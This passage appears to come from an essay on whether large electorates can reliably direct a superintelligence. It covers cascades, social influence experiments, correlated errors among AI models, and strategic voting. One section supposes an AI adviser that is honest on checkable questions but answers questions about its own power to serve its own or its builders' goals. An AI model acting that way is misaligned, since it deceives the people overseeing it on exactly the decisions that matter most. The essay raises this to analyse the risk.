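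Passing on opinions without the evidence behind them can have the opposite effect. Braha and de Aguiar model a long campaign in which uninformed voters repeatedly meet other people and adopt either their opinion or the opposite one, while a few committed leaders never change their minds. Suppose three leaders are right and two are wrong. If each voter simply followed a leader picked at random, each would be right 60% of the time, votes would be independent, and a large electorate would almost always be right. If voters instead keep copying whomever they meet, leader or fellow voter, each is still right 60% of the time, but the majority of a huge, fully mixed electorate is right only 69% of the time. In the simulations, networks with a few very well-connected people made votes more correlated and lowered accuracy, while networks in which people mostly influenced their neighbours preserved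 more independent judgement.

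## How far do shared media and AI advisers make people err together?

Even a weak correlation between voters' errors sharply lowers the effective number of voters in a large electorate. The accuracy claim therefore depends on how strongly errors correlate in practice, and on whether news, conversation and AI systems strengthen that correlation. Most of the evidence comes from small groups answering questions with known answers, which allows clean measurements, but a national vote about a superintelligence would be very different.

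### Information cascades

Errors can spread even among people who reason well. Suppose people vote publicly, one after another, on which of two plans for a superintelligence is safer. Each has studied the plans alone and reached a conclusion that is right with probability 0.6, independently of everyone else's. Each voter sees the earlier votes but not the reasons behind them.

1. Clara votes first, so she has only her own conclusion to go on. She votes for plan A.
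2. Dev can infer what Clara concluded. If he also favours A, he votes for A. If he favours B, the two conclusions cancel out, and we can suppose that he follows his own.
3. Suppose Dev votes for A. Emil now knows of two conclusions in favour of A. Even if his own favours B, A is ahead by two to one, so he votes for A whatever he thinks privately.
4. Farah realises that Emil would have voted for A either way, so his vote tells her nothing. She is in the same position as he was and also votes for A, and so does everyone after her.

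Economists call this an information cascade. If Clara and Dev had disagreed, their votes would have cancelled out and Emil would have started afresh, so the cascade begins with the first such pair who agree. Both members of a pair are right with probability *p*² and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². The cascade is therefore correct with probability

*p*² / [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 0.69

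An electorate of any size is then right about 69% of the time, roughly as often as five people voting in secret. A large secret ballot of the same people would almost always be right. A cascade has a 97% chance of starting within the first ten votes.

Cascades are fragile if people understand them. However many people have joined, the odds that the cascade is correct are only 1.5² = 2.25 to 1. A voter whose private evidence points the other way and is right 70% of the time, which gives odds of 2.33 to 1, should therefore vote against the crowd. But someone who mistook twenty matching votes for independent judgements would put the odds at 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, and follow the crowd. Individuals and small groups in experiments often make this kind of mistake, treating correlated signals as independent, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury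 theorem for multiple AI advisers*.

A secret ballot prevents a cascade during voting, but one can still form in the months beforehand, when people hear about polls, endorsements and how their friends intend to vote.

### People who see one another's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people learn what others think but not why. In Zurich, 144 students in 12 groups of 12 sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, every individual estimate for another two, and nothing about the others' answers for the remaining two. The students earned money for being close to the truth and nothing for agreeing.

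When students saw other people's estimates, their own became much more alike, but the group's error did not fall significantly. They also became more confident, and the correct answer ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates.

This result is less damaging to crowds than the title suggests, because the group's estimate didn't get worse. Under Page's diversity prediction theorem, the average squared error of individuals equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the estimates. Since the variance fell and the group's error didn't rise, individual students were on average closer to the truth after seeing the others' answers. The harm is to outsiders who consult the group, because a tight cluster of confident estimates looks more trustworthy than a wide scatter with the same centre.

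*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) also treats the finding as surprising, because Rowe, Wright and McColl found in 2005 that feedback from other people, whether statistics or arguments, made estimates more accurate.

Social influence can make a group's average guess more accurate if well-informed people are harder to sway, and less accurate if everyone listens to one person who happens to be wrong. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 100, 140 and 180, so their average is 140. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 120, 140 and 160, and the average stays at 140. If the person who guessed 100 knows the subject and refuses to move while the others do, the average falls to about 133. But if the person who guessed 180 is famous and the other two move halfway toward that guess, the average rises to 160.

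Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in food. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, decentralised networks improved the group's estimates, while centralised networks undermined their accuracy.

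Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network depends on how people's first guesses are distributed as well as on how centralised the network is. On the Zurich murder question, for example, the true number was 198 and the median first guess was 170, but a few enormous guesses raised the ordinary average to 838. (Lorenz and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the guesses instead, which gave 174.) A group that copied one typical member would have done better on this question than a group that moved toward its ordinary average.

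People in these experiments mostly exchanged numbers, but Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let participants talk in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. They asked an audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Everyone first answered alone. The audience then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight alone again.

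The average of four group answers, from 20 people in total, had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first guesses. A second chance to think can't explain this, because people also revised their answers to four questions that nobody had discussed, and the averages of those answers improved by less than 3%. In a smaller laboratory version with 100 people, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together. Discussion also made the group answers less biased than the average of the members' first guesses, so it removed some of the shared bias that averaging leaves in place.

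After the discussion, answers within each group became more alike, while the averages of different groups moved further apart. Navajas and colleagues found that a sample of people each from a different group had 26% less error than a sample of the same size that included whole groups. Conversation therefore correlated each person's errors with those of only four others, and the hundreds of separate conversations kept the crowd's answers varied. A national campaign doesn't separate people in this way, because everybody hears the same speeches.

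Estimating the height of a tower is also less emotional than deciding what to do with a superintelligence, but there is some evidence that discussion can help on divisive subjects too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Becker and others in which social influence made crowds more accurate and less polarised despite their political biases.

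### Shared records and shared teams

A mistake in a newspaper or a social media feed can reach everyone at once, unlike one made in a conversation. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that imitated this with 600 people in groups of four. Participants estimated the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. They could see a thermometer that was always right, although the experimenters had told them it might be wrong. From the second round on, they also saw one another's previous estimates.

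Some groups saw these estimates accurately. In others, each reader saw each estimate altered by a separate random error of up to five degrees, as if they had misheard it. In the rest, the error altered the estimate before it went into the shared record, so several readers could see the same wrong number.

Over the whole experiment, 7.5% of participants whose groups had errors in the shared record stayed close to their peers but far from the truth, compared with 2.9% of those with private reading errors and 4.1% of those with no errors. The gap was wider in the early rounds, when the figures were 21.5%, 10.8% and 13%. People with errors in the shared record didn't follow their peers any more closely than people with private errors did. They did worse because their peers had the same errors.

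The mathematics is similar to that of correlated voters. In a group of *N* people who all read one another's estimates, errors in the shared record add *N* − 1 times as much variance to the average message as private reading errors of the same size, because the private errors largely cancel. The ratio is only 3 in a group of four, but it grows with the audience. The measured effects were modest, and neither kind of error made participants reliably less accurate overall than people who saw accurate messages.

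It is harder to measure how much real news sources make people err together, because people choose what to read. If a newspaper's readers make the same mistake, the newspaper may have caused it, or it may have attracted people who were already inclined to make it.

Forecasting tournaments come closer to the judgements that voters make. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, reanalysed data from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people forecast world events. After allowing for the difficulty of each question and the accuracy of each forecaster, they found that two forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two on different teams. For groups of three, the ratio was 1.21. Forecasters who had received the same randomly assigned training shared no more errors than those with different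 training.

This suggests that sharing information links people's errors more than sharing a method does. But people may not have joined teams at random, so like-minded forecasters may have ended up on the same team.

Question difficulty had a much larger effect than team membership. Without adjusting for difficulty, three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as three independent forecasters of the same accuracy would be. Even trios from the most accurate tenth of forecasters were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with an expected 0.15% if their errors were independent. Forecasters who never speak to each other can still share many errors because the same events surprise them.

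### How alike are the errors of AI models?

Voters who consult different AI models may get less independent advice than they expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies. In the main test, each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the effective-number formula the nine were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Nine independent voters with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of language questions, the nine models were worth 2.35 and 2.48 independent votes.

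In Kohli's estimate, panels of ten people appear to be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same questions. This makes people look about twice as independent as the models, but the calculation is biased in their favour. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli simulated the panels by drawing labels at random from their answers. The simulated people can share errors only because some items are harder than others, so the calculation omits any other reason real people might err together.

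Kohli also treated the majority answer of the same hundred people as the truth, so a mistake that most of them made counted as the correct answer. The comparison therefore shows that models depart from the human majority together more than people do, but it can't show how often people are wrong together.

Newer, more accurate models make even more similar errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five weaker models with downloadable weights. The correlation between strong and weak models' errors was only 0.07, so adding the five weak models to six strong ones roughly doubled the effective number of voters, from 1.88 to 3.83.

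The mixed panel's errors were more independent, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three strong models. Someone who only wants the right answer should choose accurate advisers with correlated errors over a more varied panel that includes several poor ones.

Several copies of one model are barely better than a single copy. Beaumaster and Schrater gave models a transcript of the opening of a cooperative card game and asked which of two conventions each player used when giving hints. Where the transcript contained relevant evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 misread a player 11% of the time, and three copies all misread the same player 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together only 0.15% of the time. By this measure, the three copies were equivalent to 1.11 independent observers. Making the model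 reason at 13 times the length didn't help.

By contrast, a crowd of people can outperform a model that is more accurate than its average member. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o, an older model, at recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. GPT-4o was right 90% of the time and the average person 71%. But when each crowd voted, the human crowds did better than crowds of separate GPT-4o runs, and mixed crowds did better than either.

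Models also tend to make the same errors when they forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from a 2014 study by Mannes and others, not from people answering the same questions.

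The figure of 0.77 partly reflects how unpredictable the events were. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two excellent forecasters justifiably give every event a probability near 0.5. Both have errors near −0.5 when the event happens and near +0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors are almost perfectly correlated even though neither is biased.

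The table below collects these measurements. The correlations for people and the last effective number follow from the formula.

| Group | Task | Error correlation | Worth in independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | Language questions | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Ten simulated people (Kohli) | Language questions | 0.08–0.16 | 4.0–5.8 |
| Five weaker models (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.20 | 2.8 |
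| Three strong models (Hossain and colleagues) | Choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three older models (Spiro) | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The effective number of independent voters never exceeds 1/ρ. If we take the human figures at face value, even an unlimited crowd of such people would be equivalent to only about 6 to 12 independent voters, and an unlimited panel of models like Kohli's to about three at most.

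### Do people take over the models' errors?

Correlated models only damage an electorate if people believe them. Spiro looked for signs of this among Metaculus forecasters, using 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, he compared the community's forecast before the launch with its forecast from February 2023 or later. The forecasts had moved somewhat toward the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But they had also moved toward the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no significant shift toward the models' answers.

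This is weak evidence that AI leaves forecasters unaffected. Even if the effect it estimated were real, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The second forecast on each question could date from just over two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people had built it into their work. Spiro also measured how far forecasts moved toward those of models released later, which forecasters could not have consulted. Metaculus forecasters had little reason to defer to the models anyway, because their own average squared error was 0.084, compared with at least 0.161 for the models.

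Spiro also found that the community's biases before ChatGPT resembled the models' biases across five subject areas, with a correlation of 0.87. He suggests that the models had learned these biases from human writing. Five subject areas are too few to establish this, but if he is right, a model would tend to confirm voters' existing mistakes.

Experiments that give people AI advice directly do find that it influences them. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 people to make predictions about strangers, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants answered, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then answered again. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations. People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one, but five advisers brought no further gain. When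 the advisers strongly agreed, people relied on them too much.

AI advice could also make people's wishes more alike, which matters for the damping claim. Kohli describes work by Jiang and others (2025), who found that different language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests and called this an "artificial hivemind". If millions of people ask such models what a good future would look like, they may get much the same few ideas. Pooling their wishes would then give less protection against a bad idea that recurs across the models' answers.

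### When the superintelligence advises its own controllers

Voters who direct a superintelligence would probably ask it factual questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe, what a new law would do, or whether an irreversible plan could go wrong. The system would then be a common cause affecting every voter. Its advice could be false even if it faithfully carried out their decisions.

Whether this helps or hurts depends on the adviser's accuracy and on how many voters defer to it. Take the first vaccine electorate again, whose voters are right with probability 0.7 when the safety trial is sound (80% of the time) and 0.4 when it misleads. Now suppose that some voters simply accept the system's answer, and that its errors are unrelated to those of the trial. A huge electorate is then right this often:

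| Share of voters who defer | Adviser right 99% of the time | Adviser right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 92% |
| 40% | 99% | 60% |
| All | 99% | 60% |

When 20% of voters defer to the adviser, the majority is wrong only if the adviser is wrong and the trial is misleading. If the trial is misleading but the adviser is right, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% of voters choose correctly. If the adviser is wrong but the trial is sound, 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% do. The majority is right despite either error alone when between about 17% and 29% of voters defer. Above that range, the majority is right exactly when the adviser is.

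An honest and highly capable adviser therefore makes the electorate much more accurate, even if everyone defers to it. A mediocre adviser also helps when few people defer, but makes the electorate less accurate when many do. But if the adviser bases its answer on the same misleading trial, it adds no information, and the electorate is still right only 80% of the time.

Once most voters defer to the same AI system, the number of voters no longer affects accuracy. A single ruler who followed that system's advice would be right just as often, so on questions of fact, accuracy is no reason to prefer an electorate.

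As with the opinion leader described earlier, voters can outvote a mistaken adviser only if the share who defer to it is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is the competence of the other voters. This limit is 2% at a competence of 0.51 and 44% at 0.9. But *p* must be their competence on the questions that the adviser gets wrong. If people also find those questions hardest, *p* may be below one half, and a large electorate will then be wrong whether or not anyone defers.

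An AI adviser's good track record offers limited reassurance. The system might answer 99% of questions correctly, including those voters can check, such as next week's weather or the cost of a bridge. The other 1% could include every question about how much power the system should have. Its answers to those might serve its own goals or those of its builders, and nobody could check them before an irreversible decision. If so, even a large electorate that deferred to the system would get all of the most important questions wrong.

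The three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were worth only 1.11 observers, which suggests that asking several copies of the system would add little to asking one. If a hundred million voters each privately asked their own copy, they would be in almost the same position as if they had all read one announcement. The small correlation between strong and weak models suggests that a different model would be more independent, but it might not follow a superintelligence's reasoning well enough to find the flaw.

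A large random panel could still help find a mistake in the AI system's advice, since it is likely to include one of the few people who would notice. But the other members would then have to believe this person rather than the system, which may be far better at arguing. The decision procedure would have to protect their independent judgement from such an adviser.

### Why good panels look divided

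Sasahara and colleagues show that even an ideal panel of independent and competent advisers usually looks divided, so the amount of agreement can mislead voters about whether an answer is reliable.

They count a panel of *K* advisers as visibly split if at least two are on each side. It is not split if everyone is right, everyone is wrong, or exactly one adviser differs from the rest. Writing *q* for 1 − *p*, the probability of a visible split is

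1 − *p*ᴷ⁻¹(*p* + *Kq*) − *q*ᴷ⁻¹(*q* + *Kp*)

Suppose 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time. All 20 are right about 12% of the time, and exactly one is wrong about 27% of the time. The chance that nearly all are wrong is negligible, so the panel is visibly split, with at least two advisers on each side, about 61% of the time. Its majority is still right more than 99.999% of the time.

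As the panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become almost certain, but at different speeds. Each additional adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(*pq*) and the chance of near-unanimity by roughly *p*, where *p* is each adviser's accuracy and *q* = 1 − *p*. These factors are equal when *p* = 4/5. If advisers are less accurate than this, a visible split is more likely than a correct majority in a large enough panel. This takes a panel of 6 at an accuracy of 0.6 and 14 at 0.7. The two events often happen together, so a split doesn't mean the majority is wrong.

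A close vote is still a reason to trust the majority a little less. If 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time on average, but only 85% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

By the same reasoning, voters in an electorate will normally disagree even under Condorcet's assumptions. If 100 million independent voters each have a competence of 0.6, about 40 million of them will vote for the wrong option on each question. Unless the question is very easy, near-unanimity suggests a common cause, as Goodin and Estlund warned. Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing how often panels split with how often they would split if their members were independent. If panels split less often than expected, after allowing for easy questions and unequal ability, their members probably share errors.

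Each of the nine models in Kohli's main test was right about 68% of the time. If their errors had been independent and every question equally hard, all nine would have been right on about 3% of items and all wrong on fewer than one item. They were all right on 29% of items and all wrong on 5%, or 51 items. Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shared errors. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent models.

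People's instincts about agreement seem poorly suited to such panels. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment relied too heavily on advisers who agreed, and wide disagreement confused them. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. Voters who asked several copies of one superintelligence would rarely see even one dissenter and could easily mistake the copies' agreement for proof.

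## Would people vote for what they believe is right?

Condorcet took sincere voting for granted, which seems safe when everybody wants the right outcome. But in the model of Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, all voters share that aim, and sincere voting is still not a Nash equilibrium. (In a Nash equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour.)

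### When one vote decides the result

This example has the same structure as their model. Grace, Hana and Ivo vote by majority on whether a superintelligence should carry out a plan. The plan is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. All three want to approve a safe plan and reject a dangerous one, and they consider the two mistakes equally bad. Each has examined the plan alone. If it is dangerous, each notices a warning sign with probability 0.6. If it is safe, each sees a false warning with probability 0.05. So everyone is better than chance in both cases, and their observations are independent given whether the plan is safe or dangerous, as the conditional jury theorem requires.

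Grace sees no warning. Her own evidence puts the probability of danger at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.95), or about 0.30, so a sincere vote would be to approve. But her vote changes the result only if Hana and Ivo disagree. If they vote sincerely, a disagreement means that exactly one of them saw a warning, which has probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 if the plan is dangerous and 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 if it is safe. Including her own observation, the odds that the plan is dangerous are then

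(0.48 × 0.4) / (0.095 × 0.95) ≈ 2.1 to 1

Grace's vote matters in only one situation, and in that situation the plan is probably dangerous. She should therefore vote to reject the plan, even though she believes it is safe.

The effect is stronger in larger groups. With 101 voters, a tie among the other 100 would mean fifty warnings, whereas a safe plan would produce about five. *Commitee decisions* likewise explains that voting on one's own evidence is in general not an equilibrium when a jury is large. One exception is when warnings and reassurances are equally reliable. Grace would then learn nothing from a tie among the others, and she could vote sincerely.

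If all three reasoned like Grace, they would reject every plan, whatever they had seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reasoning undermines itself, because it assumes the others vote sincerely.

Andrew McLennan replied in 1998 that strategic voting need not do any harm when voters share a goal. Of all the ways the voters could behave, the one most likely to produce the right decision must be an equilibrium. If one voter could gain by departing from it, everyone would gain, so it wouldn't have been the best. This equilibrium is at least as accurate as sincere voting, because sincere voting is one of the ways they could behave.

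In the example's best equilibrium under majority rule, Grace votes against every plan while Hana and Ivo vote sincerely. The group then rejects a plan whenever Hana or Ivo sees a warning. This makes the group right 87% of the time, compared with 82% if all three vote sincerely.

McLennan's argument shows that a good equilibrium exists, but not that voters will find it. All three rejecting everything is also an equilibrium, since no single vote could then change the result, and a group that votes this way is right only half the time. Three friends could agree that Grace will be the permanent opponent, but a hundred million strangers would struggle to divide up such roles.

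It may be easier to change the voting rule. The encyclopedia notes that a suitable rule can make sincere voting rational again. If a single vote were enough to reject the plan, Grace, Hana and Ivo could all vote sincerely, and they would be right 90% of the time.

### Requiring unanimity

People might want to require unanimous approval before a superintelligence does anything irreversible, much as many courts require a unanimous jury. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1999) uses a jury of three to explain why this can backfire. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, each juror has private evidence that is right 80% of the time, and all three want to convict if the probability of guilt is above 70%.

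A juror's vote matters only if both of the others vote to convict, because a single vote to acquit frees the defendant. If her own evidence points to innocence but both of the others sincerely vote to convict, two of the three pieces of evidence point to guilt, which makes the probability of guilt 0.8. She should therefore vote to convict despite her own evidence.

In the equilibrium, jurors whose evidence points to innocence sometimes vote to convict. In a jury of twelve, they do so 71% of the time. The table gives the resulting errors for twelve jurors with the same quality of evidence. In the rows for 7 and 8 votes, sincere voting is an equilibrium.

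| Probability of guilt needed to convict | Votes needed | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 of 12 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 12 of 12 | 4% | 51% |
| 0.99 | 8 of 12 | 0.06% | 7% |
| 0.99 | 12 of 12 | 0.03% | 79% |

If everyone voted sincerely, a unanimity rule would convict an innocent person about four times in a billion. With strategic jurors and a reasonable-doubt threshold of 0.7, unanimity convicts ten times as many innocent people as a simple majority and acquits far more guilty ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved in 1998 that enlarging the jury doesn't remove the risk of convicting an innocent person. With these numbers, that risk approaches 5% as the jury grows.

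High stakes change this result. A threshold of 0.99 suits a decision where wrongly approving a plan would be 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. At that threshold, voters under unanimity become much more cautious. They approve a dangerous plan only 0.03% of the time, but they also reject 79% of the good ones. If only eight votes out of twelve were required, they would approve most of the good plans and allow slightly more disasters.

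Unanimity does better when jurors can talk or a case can be retried. Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added communication and mistrials to the model and found general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. If both verdicts require unanimity and disagreement leads to a new trial, a vote also matters when everyone else wants to acquit, so being decisive is no longer a sign of guilt. Feddersen and Pesendorfer object that repeated trials waste evidence, because one larger jury using majority rule would make fewer errors of both kinds from the same expected number of observations.

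Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the unanimity prediction in a laboratory in 2000, with groups of three and six people whose private evidence was right 70% of the time. When conviction required a unanimous vote and there was no discussion, people with evidence of "innocence" voted to "convict" 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The equilibrium predictions were 31% and 65%.

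People did vote strategically, but unanimity still led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, contrary to the theory. This is partly because all six people have to vote guilty to convict an innocent person, so moderately less strategic voting than the theory predicts makes wrongful convictions much rarer. At the observed strategic voting rate of 48%, six people would convict an innocent person less than 7% of the time, compared with 19% in equilibrium.

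*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used a larger jury and a higher threshold, and also found less strategic voting than the theory predicts. Unlike real voters, subjects in such experiments usually know exactly how reliable their evidence is. But Li and Suzuki (2015) withheld this information in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, and people still voted strategically.

### Abstaining and leaving the decision to others

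Uninformed voters can do the most good by not voting. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) imagine a choice between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is either high or low. Everyone prefers the alternative if its cost is low. Uninformed voters believe with probability 0.9 that the cost is high, and at least one voter knows the actual cost.

If all the uninformed people vote for the status quo, one of their votes can matter only if somebody has voted for the alternative. Only informed voters would do that, and only when the cost is low, so an uninformed vote for the status quo changes the result only when the status quo is the wrong choice. If all the uninformed people voted for the alternative, each would prefer to switch to the status quo. If they all abstain, the informed voters decide.

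The full model adds partisans, who support one candidate whatever the facts. Suppose 36% of the electorate always support one candidate, 28% always support the other, and 36% are independents, a tenth of whom are informed. Some of the uninformed independents, 8% of the electorate, vote for the candidate with fewer partisans to cancel out the other's advantage. The remaining uninformed independents, about 24% of the electorate, abstain. The informed independents, who make up 3.6%, then determine the winner. In a large enough electorate, the result is almost certainly the one that fully informed voters would have chosen.

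Feddersen and Pesendorfer assume that some voters know the truth with certainty, but abstention can be rational even without such voters. In McMurray's *Aggregating Information by Voting*, expertise varies continuously and everyone tentatively favours one side. Many people still abstain, because the other voters are more likely to vote for the better policy than for the worse one.

In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010) varied the number of partisans, the size of the electorate and how likely each option was to be right. Voters behaved as if they understood the curse, though they didn't adjust to it completely. Turnout, margins of victory and the quality of decisions closely matched the theory's predictions. But the subjects knew whether they were informed, whereas in a vote about a superintelligence, many badly informed people might think they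 were experts.

Higher stakes don't weaken the case for abstaining in this model. Voting takes no effort, and uninformed people want informed people to decide even more when a mistake would be terrible. In practice, high stakes could easily lead more uninformed people to vote, because they may feel they must not miss an important vote.

Large elections can also pool information when hardly anyone votes on private evidence. In *Voting behavior and information aggregation in elections with private information* (1997), Feddersen and Pesendorfer consider voters who all have some evidence but have different preferences. Some might accept a risky plan on slight evidence that it is safe, while others would demand near-proof. As the electorate grows, the share of people whose evidence affects their vote approaches zero, yet the winner is the option voters would have chosen if everyone had known everything.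 Even if only one person in a thousand votes on evidence, an electorate of 100 million has 100,000 such voters.

This result generally fails if the distribution of preferences is uncertain. A close race could then mean that the evidence is mixed, or that more people than expected dislike the plan, and voters can't tell which. This uncertainty seems likely when a superintelligence offers options nobody has considered before, though good polling could reduce it.

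### When voters want different things

In a jury, evidence of guilt makes everyone more willing to convict. But evidence that a superintelligence's economic plan would move income from owners to workers would raise support among workers and lower it among owners. Bhattacharya (2013) shows in *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections* that elections still produce the result informed voters would choose, under any voting rule, if a given change in the evidence is always more likely to move a randomly chosen voter toward one particular option than away from it.

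Without this condition, the reasoning that helped voters with a common goal can mislead them. The information in a tied vote pushes everyone's choice in the same direction when voters share a goal, but if their interests conflict, it can push workers toward yes and owners toward no, and these changes partly cancel.

Kim and Fey (2005) study an electorate in which two groups always want opposite things, but which candidate benefits each group depends on unknown facts. They find equilibria in which the minority's preferred candidate almost surely wins under one set of facts, which can leave up to two thirds of the electorate dissatisfied. This is worse than an ordinary conflict of interest, where at least the larger group gets its way.

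Voters don't have to agree about everything to avoid this. In *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections*, Bhattacharya (2021) places two policies on a line, such as from less to more redistribution, and lets voters be unsure where each policy lies. The result depends on whether voters know which of the two is further to the left. They would often know this about two party platforms, but they might not know it about two plans for an economy run by a superintelligence, because they could be unsure even whether each plan would increase or reduce equality.

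The way votes are counted also limits what a group can get right, even when its members have the same goals. *Full Information Equivalence in Large Elections* (Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga, 2022) gives a condition for pooling information under a large family of scoring rules, which add up points from each ballot. Suppose a drug is safe if 50% of users notice a symptom, but unsafe if either 20% or 80% do, and users vote yes or no on whether it is safe. If everyone votes according to whether they had the symptom, the share voting yes changes in a straight line as the symptom becomes more common, so it can't be above half at 50% and below half at both 20% and 80%. No such way of voting can give the right answer in all three cases, although counting the users who noticed the symptom would.

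### Why learn about the question?

The discussion so far has assumed that voters get their evidence without effort. If learning takes effort, voters have less reason to do it when their vote is unlikely to decide the outcome. Economists call the result rational ignorance. Feddersen and Pesendorfer expect that in a large election, only people who can get information with almost no effort would acquire it. In 2006, César Martinelli worked out how this affects the accuracy of elections and found less harm than one might expect.

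Suppose two options are equally likely to be right. Write *V* for what the right decision is worth to a voter, *P* for the chance that this voter is decisive, and *kx*² for the cost of raising competence from ½ to ½ + *x*. The voter's net gain is

*PVx* − *kx*²

which is largest when *x* = *PV* / 2*k*. Now suppose that complete certainty would cost an eighth of what the right decision is worth, so that *k*/4 = *V*/8. Then *x* simply equals *P*, up to the maximum of one half. If everyone behaves in this way and their errors are independent, the results are:

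| Voters | Competence of each | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 90% |
| 1,001 | 0.516 | 84% |
| 100 million | 0.50005 | 84% |

A single ruler always decides the result and so learns everything, while each voter in an electorate of 100 million learns almost nothing. Larger groups gain accuracy from pooling more votes, but they lose at least as much because everyone puts in less effort. This contradicts the claim that larger groups are more accurate, even if voters are unbiased and no common cause influences their votes.

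Martinelli found that if a little information is easy enough to acquire, for instance if the effort required rises with the cube of the amount learned instead of the square, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the electorate grows, even though each voter's effort shrinks toward zero. People who pick up a little knowledge from the news or from friends may satisfy this condition. But information this easy to get is also the most likely to come from a source that everyone shares.

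A majority is more likely to be right when the stakes are high. If the right decision is worth a hundred times as much to each voter and learning takes the same effort, each voter's chance of being right in the electorate of 100 million rises only from 0.50005 to 0.50014, but the majority is right 99.8% of the time. Caring about other people helps even more. If voters value each fellow citizen's welfare at a thousandth of their own, each has about 100,000 times as much at stake as a selfish voter, and the chance of a wrong majority falls to a few in a million.

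All of this requires voters to expect a close race. In an evenly divided electorate of 100 million, one vote is decisive about once in 12,500 elections. If voters expect one side to get 51%, the chance of casting the decisive vote is so small that no plausible stake would make learning worthwhile. According to the encyclopedia, members of very large bodies may also feel less responsible and so put less effort into judging well.

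It also notes that many people vote partly to express an opinion or to be honest. When the chance of changing the result is tiny, even a slight wish of this kind outweighs any strategic reason to vote insincerely. This is a good reason to doubt that many people would think like Grace in a national vote. But it doesn't solve the problem of rational ignorance, since people can express an opinion without having studied the question. Very high stakes could also make strategic voting worthwhile. If the outcome were worth $1 million to a voter, one chance in 12,500 of deciding it would be worth $80, enough to tempt some people to vote against their beliefs.

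### Exaggerated wishes

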